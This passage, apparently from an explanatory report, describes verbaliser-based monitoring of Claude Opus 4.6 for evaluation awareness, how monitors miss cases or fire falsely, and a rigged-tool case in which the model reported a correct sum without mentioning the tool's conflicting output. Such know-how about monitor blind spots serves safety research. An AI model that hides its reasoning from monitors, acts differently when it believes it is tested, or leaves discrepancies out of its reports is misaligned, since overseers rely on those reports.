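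Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty during the main training that helped to keep the text readable. They measured success as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the texts leave out a fair amount of what is in the activations.

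Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, partly to look for evaluation awareness that didn't appear in the model's answers. One test gave the model information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model did not blackmail him. Its reasoning did not refer to a test, but the verbaliser's output described the scenario as "designed to manipulate me".

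There is no direct record of whether a model takes a situation for a test, so the researchers checked whether the descriptions changed when they should. They sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each token. They counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test in the right sense. A language model judged the descriptions, and its judgements matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

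- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. On 10 of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. Among 50 real coding sessions, 2 counted as aware.
- They steered the model towards or against evaluation awareness on six evaluations. The share of aware transcripts rose or fell accordingly on all six.
- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question into a request from a chemist with a puzzling sample. The share fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

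The steering result is the least informative of these. If researchers add a direction that represents being tested, a good verbaliser should mention tests whether or not the model acts on that information. The other two results are closer to ordinary use, but they may partly reflect the format of the prompts. A model can represent that a prompt looks like an exam question without concluding anything about its own situation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues said that this distinction was the main difficulty in designing the judge. The two coding sessions that counted as aware were both conversations about designing evaluations, so even there the topic of the conversation could be mistaken for the model's awareness of being tested.

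The figure of 2 in 50 is also a rough estimate, since true rates from about 0.5% to 14% could plausibly produce it. A transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 sampled descriptions mentions a test, so if one description in 1,000 did so by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. The method can also miss real awareness. If awareness showed in only 1% of a response's tokens, the sample would include none of them about 60% of the time. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model stated openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the scores to compare conditions, not as the probability that a model thinks it is being tested.

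Individual descriptions contain many errors. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred at several tokens rather than appearing once. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but claims about what the model believes cannot be checked this way.

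A builder can test a fixed label thoroughly and then rely on it many times. A fresh description can fit the context better, but a correct description of one transcript is little evidence that the next description will be true. The verbaliser that writes these descriptions can also receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. For the Claude models, about 95% of its training data resembled general pretraining text, while audits mostly concern conversations and agents.

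The method takes too much compute to monitor everything. Each description is about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens. The method is more useful for investigating a transcript after a monitor that needs less compute has raised an alert.

One such investigation shows why an alert about deception should be checked. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. They also suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, confirmed that the model had relied more on its own earlier answer than on the tool's. The researchers concluded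 that the model had detected the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

### Checks before relying on a monitor

Anyone who depends on a monitor should ask for tests on transcripts that match its intended use in length, language and tools. The tests should include many benign transcripts, because a tester needs about 3,000 without a false alert to be 95% confident that the monitor fires on fewer than 0.1% of benign transcripts. Some of these should be difficult cases. Kramár and colleagues used harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened, and their selected probe fired on 6.7% of them.

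Misses require a different test, because reading unflagged transcripts at random would almost never uncover one. Testers have to plant bad transcripts and count how many the monitor fails to flag. Even if it catches all of 30 planted cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%. The result also applies only to the kinds of bad behaviour the testers thought of, which is a reason to have people who didn't build the monitor write some of the cases.

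Labels and thresholds also need regular renewal, because a model update or new users can change what activates a feature. Qu's monitor still worked after further training, but its builder could only know that by testing it again. A labeller can repeat the original procedure on recent traffic, using examples from the whole range of activation as well as the top, and record in the label's entry the data and model version it now covers. A sudden rise or fall in the number of alerts is a reason to do this early. The attention probe's behaviour on long prompts shows why a fall matters.

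As a further safeguard, the company can compare the monitor with an independent signal. Suppose a second check in the invented example fires on 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of benign ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If the company acts only when both fire, it gets 81 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so precision rises from 8% to 89%, but it misses 19 bad transcripts instead of 10. If it acts when either fires, it misses only one bad transcript but gets about 11,000 false alerts.

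Those gains depend on the two checks making unrelated mistakes. If the second check also fired on half of the monitor's false alerts, about 500 would remain and precision would be 14%. Two detectors can easily share mistakes. If Smith and colleagues had not noticed the question marks, every detector trained on their data could have learned that questions are harmless, and agreement between those detectors would have been little evidence that they were right. A better second signal comes from a different source, such as a record of what an agent did to its working files.
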